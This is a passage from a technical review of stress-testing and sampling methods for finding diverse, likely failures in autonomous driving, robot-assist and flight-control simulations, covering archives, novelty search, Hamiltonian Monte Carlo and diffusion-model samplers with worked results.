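With the new reward, the three failure types have shares of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. Their entropy is 0.942, so the effective number of types is $e^{0.942} \approx 2.57$, compared with 1 for the standard reward and a maximum of 3. This gain is useful because both new types point to possible faults in the driving policy.

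The source of the gain is less clear, because the reward both guides the search and ranks the failures for the final list. The standard search may have found failures with cars following too closely and left them off the list because 25 likelier failures ranked above them. To separate the two effects, a tester could store every failure from the standard search and choose a varied set of 25. If that set contained all three types, the tester would not need to change the reward. The counts also appear to come from a single run of each search, and tree search can give different results with a different random seed.

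Fifteen of the 25 failures still involved a pedestrian approaching a car that was not at fault. The solver can get a bonus within this group by varying the pedestrian's route. If a pedestrian makes a 2-metre detour for half the run and then walks into the stopped car, the detour adds 1 metre to the average distance. A car that fails to brake and ends up 4 metres further along during the last tenth of the run adds only 0.4 metres. The harmless detour therefore receives a larger bonus than the dangerous driving. Corso and colleagues planned to combine this reward with their blame reward, which would at least exclude the crashes that the car could not prevent.

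The journal article *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) develops the approach further with a tree-search implementation. Du and Driggs-Campbell added information about driving to the reward and found more diverse and more relevant failures at a crosswalk than the basic method did. This supports the earlier result but is not independent of it, since both also worked on the study with Corso. In their 2023 work with human labels, they did not include any comparison with earlier failures in the reward, so any variety it produced was a side effect.

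### An archive with a place for each kind of scenario

A bonus trades off against the rest of the reward, so a tester has to find the right balance. An archive avoids this by comparing each scenario only with others in the same cell, meaning those whose chosen features fall into the same intervals.

The standard algorithm for filling an archive is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015. It works as follows:

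1. Generate some scenarios at random, simulate them, and measure the features and the quality of each.
2. Put each scenario in its cell if the cell is empty or the scenario there has a lower quality. Otherwise, discard it.
3. Pick a stored scenario at random, change its parameters slightly and simulate the result.
4. Place or discard the new scenario by the same rule, and repeat from step 3.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) uses MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that helps a person pick up a bottle. The person steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot infers which of two or three bottles the person wants and moves towards it. A scenario's quality is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds, so higher quality means the robot did worse.

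A tiny archive for this task might use two features, each with two intervals. The bottles are either close together or far apart, and the person steers either accurately or erratically. The table shows what happens to six invented scenarios in this archive.

| Scenario | Bottles | Steering | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random | Close | Erratic | 7 s | Fills an empty cell |
| 2, random | Far apart | Erratic | 5 s | Fills an empty cell |
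| 3, random | Close | Accurate | 4 s | Fills an empty cell |
| 4, a variation of 1 | Close | Erratic | 9 s | Replaces scenario 1 |
| 5, a variation of 2 | Far apart | Erratic | 3 s | Discarded |
| 6, a variation of 3 | Close | Accurate | 10 s | Replaces scenario 3 |

A search for the single slowest scenario would probably have discarded scenario 3, which took only 4 seconds. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other scenario is in its cell, and a small change to it then produces a failure with accurate steering. Nikolaidis calls such intermediate scenarios stepping stones.

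In the real study, each scenario consisted of the positions of the bottles on a table and five sideways errors, of up to 5 centimetres each, in the simulated person's path. The archive had about 2,500 cells. MAP-Elites began with 100 random scenarios and then varied stored ones, typically moving bottles by about 1 centimetre and the person's path by half a centimetre. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared it with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that draws candidates from a normal distribution and keeps adjusting it towards the best ones. They ran each method five times for each choice of features, with 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the average share of cells filled.

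| Features | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how rational the steering looks | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between two bottles; size of the steering errors | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance to the nearest of two other bottles; size of the steering errors | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

MAP-Elites filled the most cells every time, but its lead over random sampling was much larger with the first pair of features. Almost any random error in the path makes the person's steering look irrational, so random scenarios cluster at one end of that axis. Random sampling covered the range of errors themselves more easily. A tester can therefore get a rough idea of whether an archive search is worthwhile by plotting the features of a few hundred random scenarios. If they already spread across most of the grid, an archive search will gain less.

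The study also reports the total quality of each archive. With the first pair of features, dividing this total by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 6.4 seconds for MAP-Elites and 7.3 seconds for CMA-ES, so the scenarios CMA-ES found were harder for the robot on average. MAP-Elites had the higher total because it filled about two and a half times as many cells, including many in which the robot performed well. Those cells help show where the robot stops working.

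### What the axes can and cannot separate

Fontaine and Nikolaidis expected the robot to fail when the steering was erratic and the bottles were close together, and the archive confirmed this. The robot also failed when the steering was almost perfect, which they did not expect. Replaying those scenarios showed that one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the robot stopped at the first on its way to the second.

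The failure came from the robot's cost function, which fell as the arm came near a bottle and made the robot too confident that the person wanted the nearest one. The robot then moved towards that bottle with enough force to cancel the person's gentle push in the other direction. Removing the part of the cost function that fell near a bottle fixed the failure. The researchers also reproduced some of the scenarios with a real arm and joystick, so the failures were not just a product of the simulation.

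Neither axis measured whether the bottles were in line. Two bottles 10 centimetres apart fall into the same distance interval whether they stand side by side or one behind the other. The researchers found the alignment problem only because, in some cells, the scenario with aligned bottles was the slowest. If another failure had filled those cells first, they might have missed the alignment problem. All runs that reach the time limit have the same quality, 10 seconds, and MAP-Elites replaces a scenario only with a better one. The search therefore keeps the first timeout in each cell and discards later ones, even if they have different causes.

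Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a few features, examining the failures and then adding features that the failures suggest, such as a measure of alignment. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, which limits how many a tester can add. An alignment axis with ten intervals would turn 2,500 cells into 25,000, more than the number of simulations in each of their runs. It may be better to start a second archive with alignment in place of one of the old features.

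The ranges also have to be chosen carefully. The researchers' measure of rationality has no natural maximum, so they capped it at 1,000, and many scenarios ended up in the last interval. For each distance, the archive kept only the slowest of these scenarios, even though their behaviour varied widely.

### Archives for driving

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of search to recorded traffic. It uses three situations from nuPlan, a collection of real driving data: a turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. In each test, CaDRE changes the acceleration and steering of one nearby vehicle at every step, within fixed limits, so that the vehicle's path stays fairly close to the recorded one. The car under test follows a simple rule, braking hard and steering away if another vehicle is less than 5 metres away and within 45 degrees of straight ahead.

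The archive's three features are the average change to the other vehicle's steering, the time of impact and the direction from which the vehicle hits. These are divided into 10, 20 and 20 intervals, which gives 4,000 cells. A collision with the car under test has a quality of 1, and a collision with any other vehicle has a quality of 0. If nothing collides, the quality is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance between the vehicle and the car under test, so closer passes score higher.

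Changing stored scenarios at random, as MAP-Elites does, wastes effort in parts of the archive that are already full. CaDRE builds on CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with CMA-ES. Instead of ranking new scenarios by quality, CMA-ME ranks them by how much they improve the archive,

$$\Delta = f(\theta') - f_{\text{old}},$$

where $f(\theta')$ is the quality of the new scenario and $f_{\text{old}}$ is the quality of the one already in its cell, or 0 if the cell is empty. A near miss with a quality of 0.6 in an empty cell improves the archive by 0.6. A collision with a quality of 1 improves it by only 0.1 if the cell already contains a scenario with a quality of 0.9, and by nothing if it contains another collision. CaDRE puts scenarios that fill empty cells first and sorts by $\Delta$ after that. The algorithm then shifts its sampling distribution towards the scenarios at the top of the list.

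When a batch brings no improvement, the search restarts from a stored scenario. Huang and colleagues make it more likely to restart next to empty cells. If $r_i$ is the share of empty cells around scenario $i$, the probability of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the strength of this preference. If 80 per cent of the cells around one scenario are empty and 20 per cent around another, the first is about 20 times as likely to be chosen when $\tau$ is 0.2, but only 1.8 times as likely when $\tau$ is 1. In a test with five vehicles, the better of two settings raised the total quality of the archive for three of them, by up to 33 per cent, and lowered it slightly for the other two. The vehicle with the lowest total, for which critical scenarios were hardest to find, gained the most.

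The main experiment gave every method the same number of simulations. The table shows the share of cells filled, averaged over five vehicles in each situation.

| Situation | Random sampling | Best method other than CaDRE | CaDRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn across traffic | 0.140 | 0.279 | 0.565 |
| High-speed lane change | 0.162 | 0.265 | 0.541 |
| U-turn | 0.188 | 0.290 | 0.542 |

CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the method that filled the next most, a gain of 103 per cent for the turn across traffic and 104 per cent for the lane change. Huang and colleagues report larger gains, of 158 and 123 per cent, because they compare CaDRE with the method that had the next-highest total quality.

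Comparing two of the other methods helps show why the archive matters. Both train 36 versions of a scenario generator together, and one also pushes the versions apart. Pushing them apart did little to produce crashes at different times and angles, raising the share of cells filled by only 0.009, 0.022 and 0.004 in the three situations. The comparison with CaDRE is tilted in its favour, however, because the score uses the same cells that guide its search, and the other methods had no information about them.

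The choice of axes can also make similar crashes look different. The intervals for the time of impact are 0.75 seconds wide, so the same side impact can fall into one cell if it happens at 6 seconds and another if it happens at 7. Extra steering that has no effect on the crash can move a scenario into a new cell too. A tester who wants to count failure modes could separate crashes by angle of impact alone, or group the stored crashes by cause afterwards.

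About 45 per cent of the cells stayed empty, and Huang and colleagues suspect that many of them are impossible to fill. In the turn across traffic, for example, no other vehicle starts near the front of the car under test, so an early head-on collision is very unlikely. CaDRE also doesn't account for lanes or barriers, so some of the crashes it finds may involve a vehicle driving where there is no road.

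The archives in both of these studies store the worst outcome in each cell, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. An archive could keep the likely failures if it ranked any failure above any safe run and ranked failures by their probability. In the example with two ways to fail, an archive with one cell for positive disturbances and one for negative ones would then keep the most likely failure of each kind, the crashes at 3 and −3.2, instead of only the most likely failure overall.

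Archives can also help balance competing aims. *EvoDrive* (2026) uses language-model agents to develop driving scenarios that are both challenging for the car and realistic. It keeps a Pareto archive, which stores a scenario unless another is better on one of these aims and at least as good on the other. In the driving simulators MetaDrive and CARLA, *EvoDrive* improved the available trade-offs between the two aims for several scenario generators. But a Pareto archive does not keep different kinds of crash apart. If a rear-end collision is slightly more challenging and slightly more realistic than a side impact, the archive drops the side impact.

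Testers can also use a grid only for scoring. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* compared test generators for lane-keeping systems by placing the failures on maps of road and driving features. The organisers choose the features, so a competitor cannot improve its score by choosing features that suit its own method.

### Protecting species

A grid has fixed boundaries, and a tester may not know how to divide a feature into sensible intervals. Species-based search instead forms groups around the scenarios it finds. Javanmardi and colleagues use a species-conserving genetic algorithm, a type of search that dates from 2002. An ordinary genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios, gives the most critical ones the most offspring, and creates the offspring by combining and randomly changing their parameters. After enough generations, nearly the whole population tends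 to resemble the most critical scenario. The modified algorithm prevents this by saving one representative of each group, called a seed:

1. Simulate every scenario in the population and sort them from most to least critical.
2. Make the most critical scenario a seed. Go down the list and make each further scenario a seed if it is more than a set distance from every existing seed.
3. Create the next generation by selection, combination and random change.
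4. For each old seed, find the least critical new scenario within the set distance and replace it with the seed if the seed is more critical. If no new scenario is that close, replace the least critical scenario in the whole population.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the final seeds.

Suppose a population contains impacts at positions 0, 1, 5 and 9 along the side of a car, with severities of 9, 8, 3 and 5, and the set distance is 2. The impact at 0 becomes the first seed. The impact at 1 is the second most severe, but it is too close to the first seed to become one itself. The impacts at 9 and 5 become seeds. If the next generation then contains only impacts between 0 and 2, the algorithm puts the seeds at 5 and 9 back into the population, where they can produce offspring.

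The result depends on what the distance measures. Javanmardi and colleagues compared two versions of the algorithm, one using their three scenario parameters (two entry times and a speed) and the other their two angles (the difference in heading and the position of the other car). A collision counts as more critical the higher the relative speed at impact, and a safe run counts as more critical the closer the cars come. They used 500 scenarios per generation for 60 generations, or about 30,000 simulations per search, and repeated each search ten times.

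With their settings, two crashes with the same difference in heading belong to different species if the other car's position differs by more than about 24 degrees. The rule for parameters is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the software rescales them first. If the formula uses plain seconds and metres per second, delaying both cars by 0.31 seconds creates a new species, although the collision is exactly the same. If each parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the delay must be 3.1 seconds. Either way, the algorithm can protect a delayed copy as though it were a new kind of crash.

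The table gives the results of one run that the researchers chose as representative.

| Environment | Distance based on | Seeds returned | Distinct groups by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Parameters | 6 | 2 |
| Intersection | Angles | 4 | 4 |
| Roundabout | Parameters | 9 | 2 |
| Roundabout | Angles | 3 | 3 |

At the intersection, all six seeds from the parameter version were side-on collisions or near-collisions. The angle version also found rear-end crashes between cars heading the same way. At the roundabout, eight of the nine parameter seeds belonged to the same group. A tester who counted seeds would have ranked the parameter version first in both places.

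The angle version also had the higher mean distance between seeds, including at the end of all ten roundabout runs. This is weaker evidence than the rear-end crashes, because the score uses the same angles that the algorithm was set to keep apart. An engineer would recognise the rear-end crashes as a different type of collision without using the score.

The experiment tests the search method more than the car, because the car never brakes or steers away. A real driving policy would prevent some of these crashes and might fail in ways that depend on its reactions, which the two angles do not describe.

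The distance threshold is the most important setting. If it is too large, the algorithm merges different failures, and if it is too small, it uses the population to preserve near-copies. A safe run can also become a seed, because any scenario far enough from the others qualifies. A tester therefore needs to remove the seeds that did not fail before counting the rest.

### Searching for novelty

All of these methods still favour severe or likely failures. Novelty search removes that preference and rewards a scenario only for being different from earlier ones. A common score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar scenarios in the search's memory,

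$$N(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are those scenarios. Using only the nearest ones avoids much of the problem with Corso and colleagues' average. For the known impacts at 0, 0 and 10, a new impact at 5 scores 5 with $k = 1$, and a copy of any known impact scores 0. A larger $k$ weakens this protection. With $k = 2$, a second impact at 10 also scores 5, because the search has found only one impact there so far.

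*EvoDriver*, presented in April 2026, uses novelty search to develop the behaviour of a vehicle that shares the road with the car under test. Each candidate is a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that controls this vehicle. The search combines and changes these trees, favouring those that make the tested car respond in new ways. The researchers used it in several traffic situations, including a merging lane and an angled intersection, and found undesirable behaviour that they argue other tests might have missed.

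Comparing the tested car's responses helps avoid one kind of repetition, because ten different manoeuvres that all make the car brake in the same way count as one result. A behaviour tree can also react to what the car does, unlike a fixed list of disturbances. The researchers' main argument for novelty, though, is that a tester who writes a detailed objective builds in expectations about what will go wrong. An unusual failure may be far from anything the objective rewards, and the steps towards it may look harmless.

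The tester's expectations still affect the search through the choice of distance measure. If it compares only the car's path, the search gets no reward for finding differences in how late the car detected a hazard. The search also gets no reward for causing a failure, so it may use most of its simulations on unusual but safe driving. In the example with two ways to fail, a search for new disturbances would soon pass both 3 and −3.2, but it would continue to 6 and beyond, even though a disturbance of 6 has a density about 700,000 times lower than one of 3. Limiting the disturbances helps, as does combining novelty with a measure of severity, which Javanmardi and colleagues note that some earlier searches have done.

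### When to use which method

The right choice depends mainly on what the tester already knows about the failures and how many simulations are affordable.

| Method | Suits a tester who | Needs a good choice of | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for difference | Already runs adaptive stress testing and wants likely failures | Trajectory distance and weight of the bonus | Harmless variation within one failure mode |
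| Archive | Can name two or three features that matter and run thousands of simulations | Features and intervals | Different failures in one cell |
| Species | Can describe a scenario with a few parameters but does not know how many failure modes to expect | Distance that separates species | Merged failures or protected copies |
| Novelty search | Does not know what failures to look for | Description of behaviour | Many new but safe or unrealistic runs |

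Of the methods that keep failures apart during the search, the reward for difference takes the least work to add to an existing set-up. It also handles long sequences of disturbances without requiring a list of features. But the evidence for it comes from small crosswalk tests with tree search, and it has more settings that can go wrong than you would expect from its short formula. Saving all the failures from an ordinary search and selecting a varied subset takes even less work, so it makes sense to try that first.

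Archives have stronger experimental support, with large gains in both robotics and driving. They are the best choice when engineers want to know where a system begins to fail, because the cells show safe and unsafe conditions side by side. Species-based search doesn't need a grid, but the published comparison uses only three parameters and a car that does not react. Novelty search is most useful when added to one of the other methods, since engineers can use its results to choose features for a later archive.

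Any of these methods should be compared with an ordinary search on the same system, because solvers with no mechanism for keeping failures apart can also differ in how varied their failures are. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) looked for ways one car could make the cars behind it crash into each other. In a single lane, a method that repeatedly resamples around its best results found about 528 failures and reinforcement learning found about 104, but the smaller set scored slightly better on both measures of coverage. With several lanes, reinforcement learning found more failures (155 against 118), but scored better on one measure of coverage and worse on the other.

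## Sampling from all failures instead of seeking the likeliest

Archives and rewards for difference separate failures only by the features the tester chose to measure. A sampler doesn't require the tester to choose features, because it draws failures at random from the failure distribution. Each failure mode should therefore appear as often as it would among real failures, provided the disturbance model $p(x)$ is realistic. In the two-sided example, with thresholds at 3 and −3.2, about 34 per cent of a large sample should lie below −3.2.

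Direct Monte Carlo sampling draws from all failures if the tester discards the safe runs, but for one simulated lunar lander it takes about 1.8 million runs on average to find each failure. Faster samplers are designed to produce the same mix of failures from far fewer runs.

### Why simple samplers struggle

The cross-entropy method draws disturbances from a simple distribution, usually a normal one, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, fits the distribution to those runs, and repeats. This works well when the failures form one compact group. In the two-sided example, a single normal distribution fitted to all the failures has a mean of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. About 64 per cent of its draws would land in the safe region between the thresholds. A mixture of two normal distributions could fit much better, but the tester would need to know there are two modes.

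The fit also gets harder with more dimensions. A normal distribution over 1,200 disturbances has 720,600 variances and covariances, far more than a few thousand runs can determine. Nearly all of its samples lie in a thin shell. If every disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, the samples are about 34.6 from the centre, give or take 0.7. Raising the standard deviation by 10 per cent moves the shell to 38.1, so the two sets of samples barely overlap. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) lists this shell as a cause of numerical instability. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) puts the practical limit at around a hundred dimensions, even for distributions designed for high-dimensional problems.

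Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't need a simple formula for the failure distribution. It starts from one failure and moves to others step by step. In the random-walk version, each step proposes a slightly different disturbance $x'$. If $x'$ causes a failure, the chain moves there with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right),$$

and otherwise it stays at $x$. The unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ cancels from the ratio. Given enough time, the chain visits failures in proportion to their probability.

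The chain can take far too long to reach every mode when there are several. In the two-sided example, a chain at 3 has to jump at least 6.2 in one step to reach the other side, because it can't stop at a safe disturbance on the way. If its steps have a standard deviation of 0.5, this will practically never happen. The chain also has to take smaller steps as the number of dimensions grows, because a large random change to hundreds of disturbances almost always makes the run much less likely.

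### Following gradients through the simulator

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, published in 2023, replaces the random walk with steps that follow a gradient. The gradient shows how a small change to each disturbance would bring the run closer to a likely failure. But the failure distribution gives every safe run a density of zero, so a safe run has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore smooth the boundary and sample from a density whose logarithm is, apart from a constant,

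$$\log p(x) - \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the run's distance from failure and equals 0 for every failing run. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the boundary sharper. Smoothing leaves the probabilities of failures unchanged relative to one another, so the tester can discard the safe runs afterwards without distorting the mix.

Many of the runs can be safe. In the two-sided example, about 35 per cent of the samples would be safe with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about 76 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The smoothed density peaks just inside the safe region, at 2.97 and 2.73 respectively, because smaller disturbances are more likely. The researchers found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked for their problems, but a tester can't just copy these values, because their effect depends on the unit of $\Delta$, such as metres or radians.

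The researchers compute the gradient with automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulation. For a pendulum with a neural-network controller, the gradient accounts for how the controller would respond to each change.

The sampling algorithm is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the current sequence of disturbances as the position of a ball on a frictionless landscape, which is lowest where the smoothed density is highest. Each iteration has three steps:

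1. Give the ball a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its motion for a while, using the gradient as the slope of the ground.
3. Move to the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H-H'})$, where $H$ is the ball's total energy at the start and $H'$ its energy at the end. Otherwise, stay at the starting point.

The third step corrects for numerical errors in the simulated motion. If the motion were exact, it would conserve energy and the algorithm would accept every move. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2012) explains that simulating motion avoids the slow exploration of a random walk. The researchers use a version called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which ends each path when it starts to double back.

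The advantage of gradient-based Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over a random walk grows with the number of dimensions $D$. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) states that, for a simple target whose components are independent and identically distributed, the work grows as $D^2$ for a random walk and as $D^{5/4}$ for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Going from 12 dimensions to 1,200 therefore multiplies the work by 10,000 for a random walk but only by about 316 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

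Gradients help much less when modes are separate, because the gradient near one mode contains no information about another mode across a region of low probability. *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith, 2018) analyses an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the rate at which either method mixes between the two falls roughly as $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which suggests that mixing takes hundreds of thousands of steps when $\sigma = 0.2$. *Learned Reference-based Diffusion Sampling for multi-modal distributions* (2024) shows chains getting stuck in one mode even in two dimensions, including with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

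The 2023 study therefore ran several chains from different starting points. The researchers tested this on an inverted pendulum, the crosswalk from the 2018 study and a lunar lander. They compared it with direct Monte Carlo sampling and particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that doesn't use gradients.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, with 1,000 samples each | 10 | 20 | 30 |
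| Failure rate, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98% | 78% | 16% |
| Failure rate, particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 17% | 0.024% |
| Failure rate, direct Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Minutes, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 22 | 40 | 375 |
| Minutes, direct Monte Carlo | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The researchers report that their method found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the other methods. Their failure rates and running times imply a larger advantage over direct sampling, about 30-fold for the pendulum and 100-fold for the crosswalk. The lander comparison is unreliable because, at the reported rate, direct sampling found only about one failure.

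At the crosswalk, the other two methods found only collisions caused mainly by sensor noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course. Some of these were the familiar crashes in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car.

The lander failed if it touched down faster than 6 metres per second. In the most likely failure, a small altitude error makes the lander seem slightly lower than it is. A larger error in the other direction then makes it seem higher than it is, so it doesn't increase its thrust when it needs to. The lander had several isolated failure modes, and the researchers ran a separate optimiser to choose a starting point for each chain.

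Running several chains can find several modes, but it doesn't sample them in the right proportions. If half the chains start on each side in the two-sided example, half the sample will come from the left instead of 34 per cent. The pendulum results suggest that something like this happened. Failures had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 when the pendulum fell in the negative direction and −28.1 when it fell in the positive direction. The overall average was −24.7, which implies that about two-thirds were in the positive direction. Failures from direct Monte Carlo sampling, which have the right mix, averaged −18.4. If the averages for the two directions are the same in that sample, only about a tenth of its failures were in the positive direction, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only about 30 failures.

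*Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (2020) proposes reweighting groups of chains after they have run, but points out that the chains may have missed a mode altogether. If a mode attracts 5 per cent of starting points, there is a 21 per cent chance that none of 30 chains will reach it.

The biggest practical obstacle is that software must be able to differentiate the whole simulation, including the system under test. The lander's original controller looked up its actions in a table, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it and tested the network instead. The network may fail in cases where the original controller would not. The commercial truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules and exchanges messages with a separate simulator. Testers usually can't differentiate a system like that, even though they can run it.

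### Learning the failure distribution with a diffusion model

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* needs no gradients from the simulator. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network best known for generating images. To train one, software gradually covers each example $x_0$ with random noise over $K$ steps:

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\,z_k,$$

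where $z_k$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and $\beta_k$ sets how much of it to add. By the last step, almost nothing of the example remains. The network learns to reverse one step at a time. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new sequence of disturbances. Different starting noise can lead to different failure modes, and the tester doesn't need to know how many there are.

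Because failures are rare, there are hardly any examples to train on at first. The researchers get around this by giving the network a second input, the robustness of the run, which measures how far the run stayed from failure. For the lander in this study, it is the distance from the edge of the landing pad. The algorithm then works towards failure in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of disturbance sequences from $p(x)$, usually 10,000, simulate them and record each run's robustness. Set a threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the runs have a robustness at or below it. Train the diffusion model on the whole batch.
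2. Choose target values at random between failure and the threshold, and have the model generate a sequence for each one.
3. Simulate these sequences and record the robustness they actually produce.
4. Store the new runs, and retrain the model on all stored runs at or below the current threshold.
5. Reset the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the new runs lie at or below it. Stop if that threshold counts as failure. Otherwise, return to step 2.

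The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for four of their problems and 0.3 for the fifth. In the second step, they ask for samples at a range of robustness values because a model trained on few or no failures can't yet reliably generate them. Easier targets keep the samples close to the training data, while harder ones explore beyond it.

A toy problem shows how much this can save. There are two disturbances, $x_0$ and $x_1$, each from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if $|x_0| \ge 3$ and $x_1 \ge 3$. The failures fill two separate corners, with a total probability of

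$$2 \times 0.00135 \times 0.00135 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}.$$

A method that only halved the probability in each round would need about 18 rounds to get there. The diffusion model took four on average. Without robustness as an input, it took eight, and its average coverage fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.80. The drop in coverage is smaller than the variation between random seeds, so the main benefit of the extra input was speed.

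The table shows all five test problems. The paper prints the toy problem's probability as 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the calculated value, so the table gives the calculated value.

| Problem | Disturbances per run | Failure | Probability of failure | Direct Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | Either corner | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 million |
| Pendulum | 100 | Tilts more than 30° | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million |
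| Intersection | 96 | Cars come too close | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Lands outside the pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion |
| F-16 | 1,200 | Hits the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million |

The F-16 test uses an automatic system that should level the wings and pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The aircraft starts at 600 feet, pointing 30 degrees down and rolled by 20 degrees. The disturbances are errors in its measured orientation and rotation.

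### Comparison with adaptive stress testing

The researchers gave the diffusion method, adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method the same number of simulations, 50,000 for the toy problem and the pendulum and 100,000 for the others. They ran each method with five random seeds and scored its trajectories against 1,000 reference failures.

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had a higher failure rate than the diffusion model (91 per cent against 67) but covered only 3 per cent of the reference failures, while the diffusion model covered 88 per cent. The gap was wider on the F-16, where adaptive stress testing covered 0.2 per cent and the diffusion model covered 98 per cent. A perfect sampler would average about 97 per cent, so the diffusion model matched it on the F-16 and fell somewhat short on the lander.

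A coverage of 0.2 per cent means that adaptive stress testing came close to only two of the 1,000 reference failures. This doesn't prove that it missed many failure modes, because a tight cluster of near-copies can miss almost all the reference failures even if those failures all belong to a single mode. The researchers list the toy problem, the pendulum and the lander as multimodal, but not the F-16. Adaptive stress testing covered less than half of the reference failures on each of those three problems.

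The cross-entropy method also found only one failure mode in the toy problem and the pendulum, although each has exactly two and the researchers gave the method a mixture of two normal distributions. Matching the number of modes wasn't enough, because both distributions can settle on the same mode if early samples happen to favour it.

The diffusion method needs about 101,500 simulation runs, including those used in training, to collect 1,000 lander failures. Direct sampling would need about 1.8 billion, roughly 18,000 times as many. For the F-16, where failures are more common, it would need about 90 times as many. Training the network also takes time, about as much as the simulations do for the three most computationally demanding problems.

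The diffusion model has no step that corrects its samples, as the accept-or-stay rule does in a Markov chain. After the first round, the algorithm doesn't use $p(x)$ directly, and the model trains increasingly on runs it generated, so a bias in one round can carry over to the next. High coverage only partly rules this out, because a few samples are enough to cover a mode that should account for half the failures.

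Results on the commercial truck planner were much weaker. Warner and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 1,000 runs instead of 50,000 or 100,000, and only nine of 300 test runs ended in a collision. Another ten were near misses, with less than 1.5 seconds to collision. The researchers classed four of the collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a planner that reacted earlier might have avoided some of them. Because direct sampling had found no collisions, the researchers had no reference sample for measuring coverage, and nine collisions are too few to show how varied the failures are.

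### An intersection with changing traffic

The original diffusion method assumes that every run starts in the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation by giving the network the starting position and velocity of the other vehicle relative to the car under test. The tester can then generate failures from any traffic situation within the training range without training a new model for each one.

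In their test, a car enters a four-way intersection from the south while another vehicle arrives from any of the four directions. The starting positions, speeds and routes vary at random. The disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle. The researchers trained a separate model for each direction, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and compared their method with the cross-entropy method. Finding the reference failures took about 770 million direct simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster.

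| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate, direct Monte Carlo | Failure rate, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0.80 | 0% | No failures |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had higher coverage in every direction, but how much it helped varied. It produced failures about 150,000 times as often as direct sampling for vehicles from the south, but only about six times as often for vehicles from the north, after 90 hours of training. Direct sampling had already found 1,892 failures from the north in 2.5 million runs, so a tester with a fast simulator might not need a diffusion model for that direction.

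The western model shows how density can hide missing failures: its density was 0.87, but it covered less than half of the reference failures.

Some missed failures don't matter. In the southern scenario, the model missed some trajectories in which the vehicles moved oddly to the side, which Wang and colleagues traced to abnormal steering after the collision. Ending each run at impact would remove such differences from the comparison.

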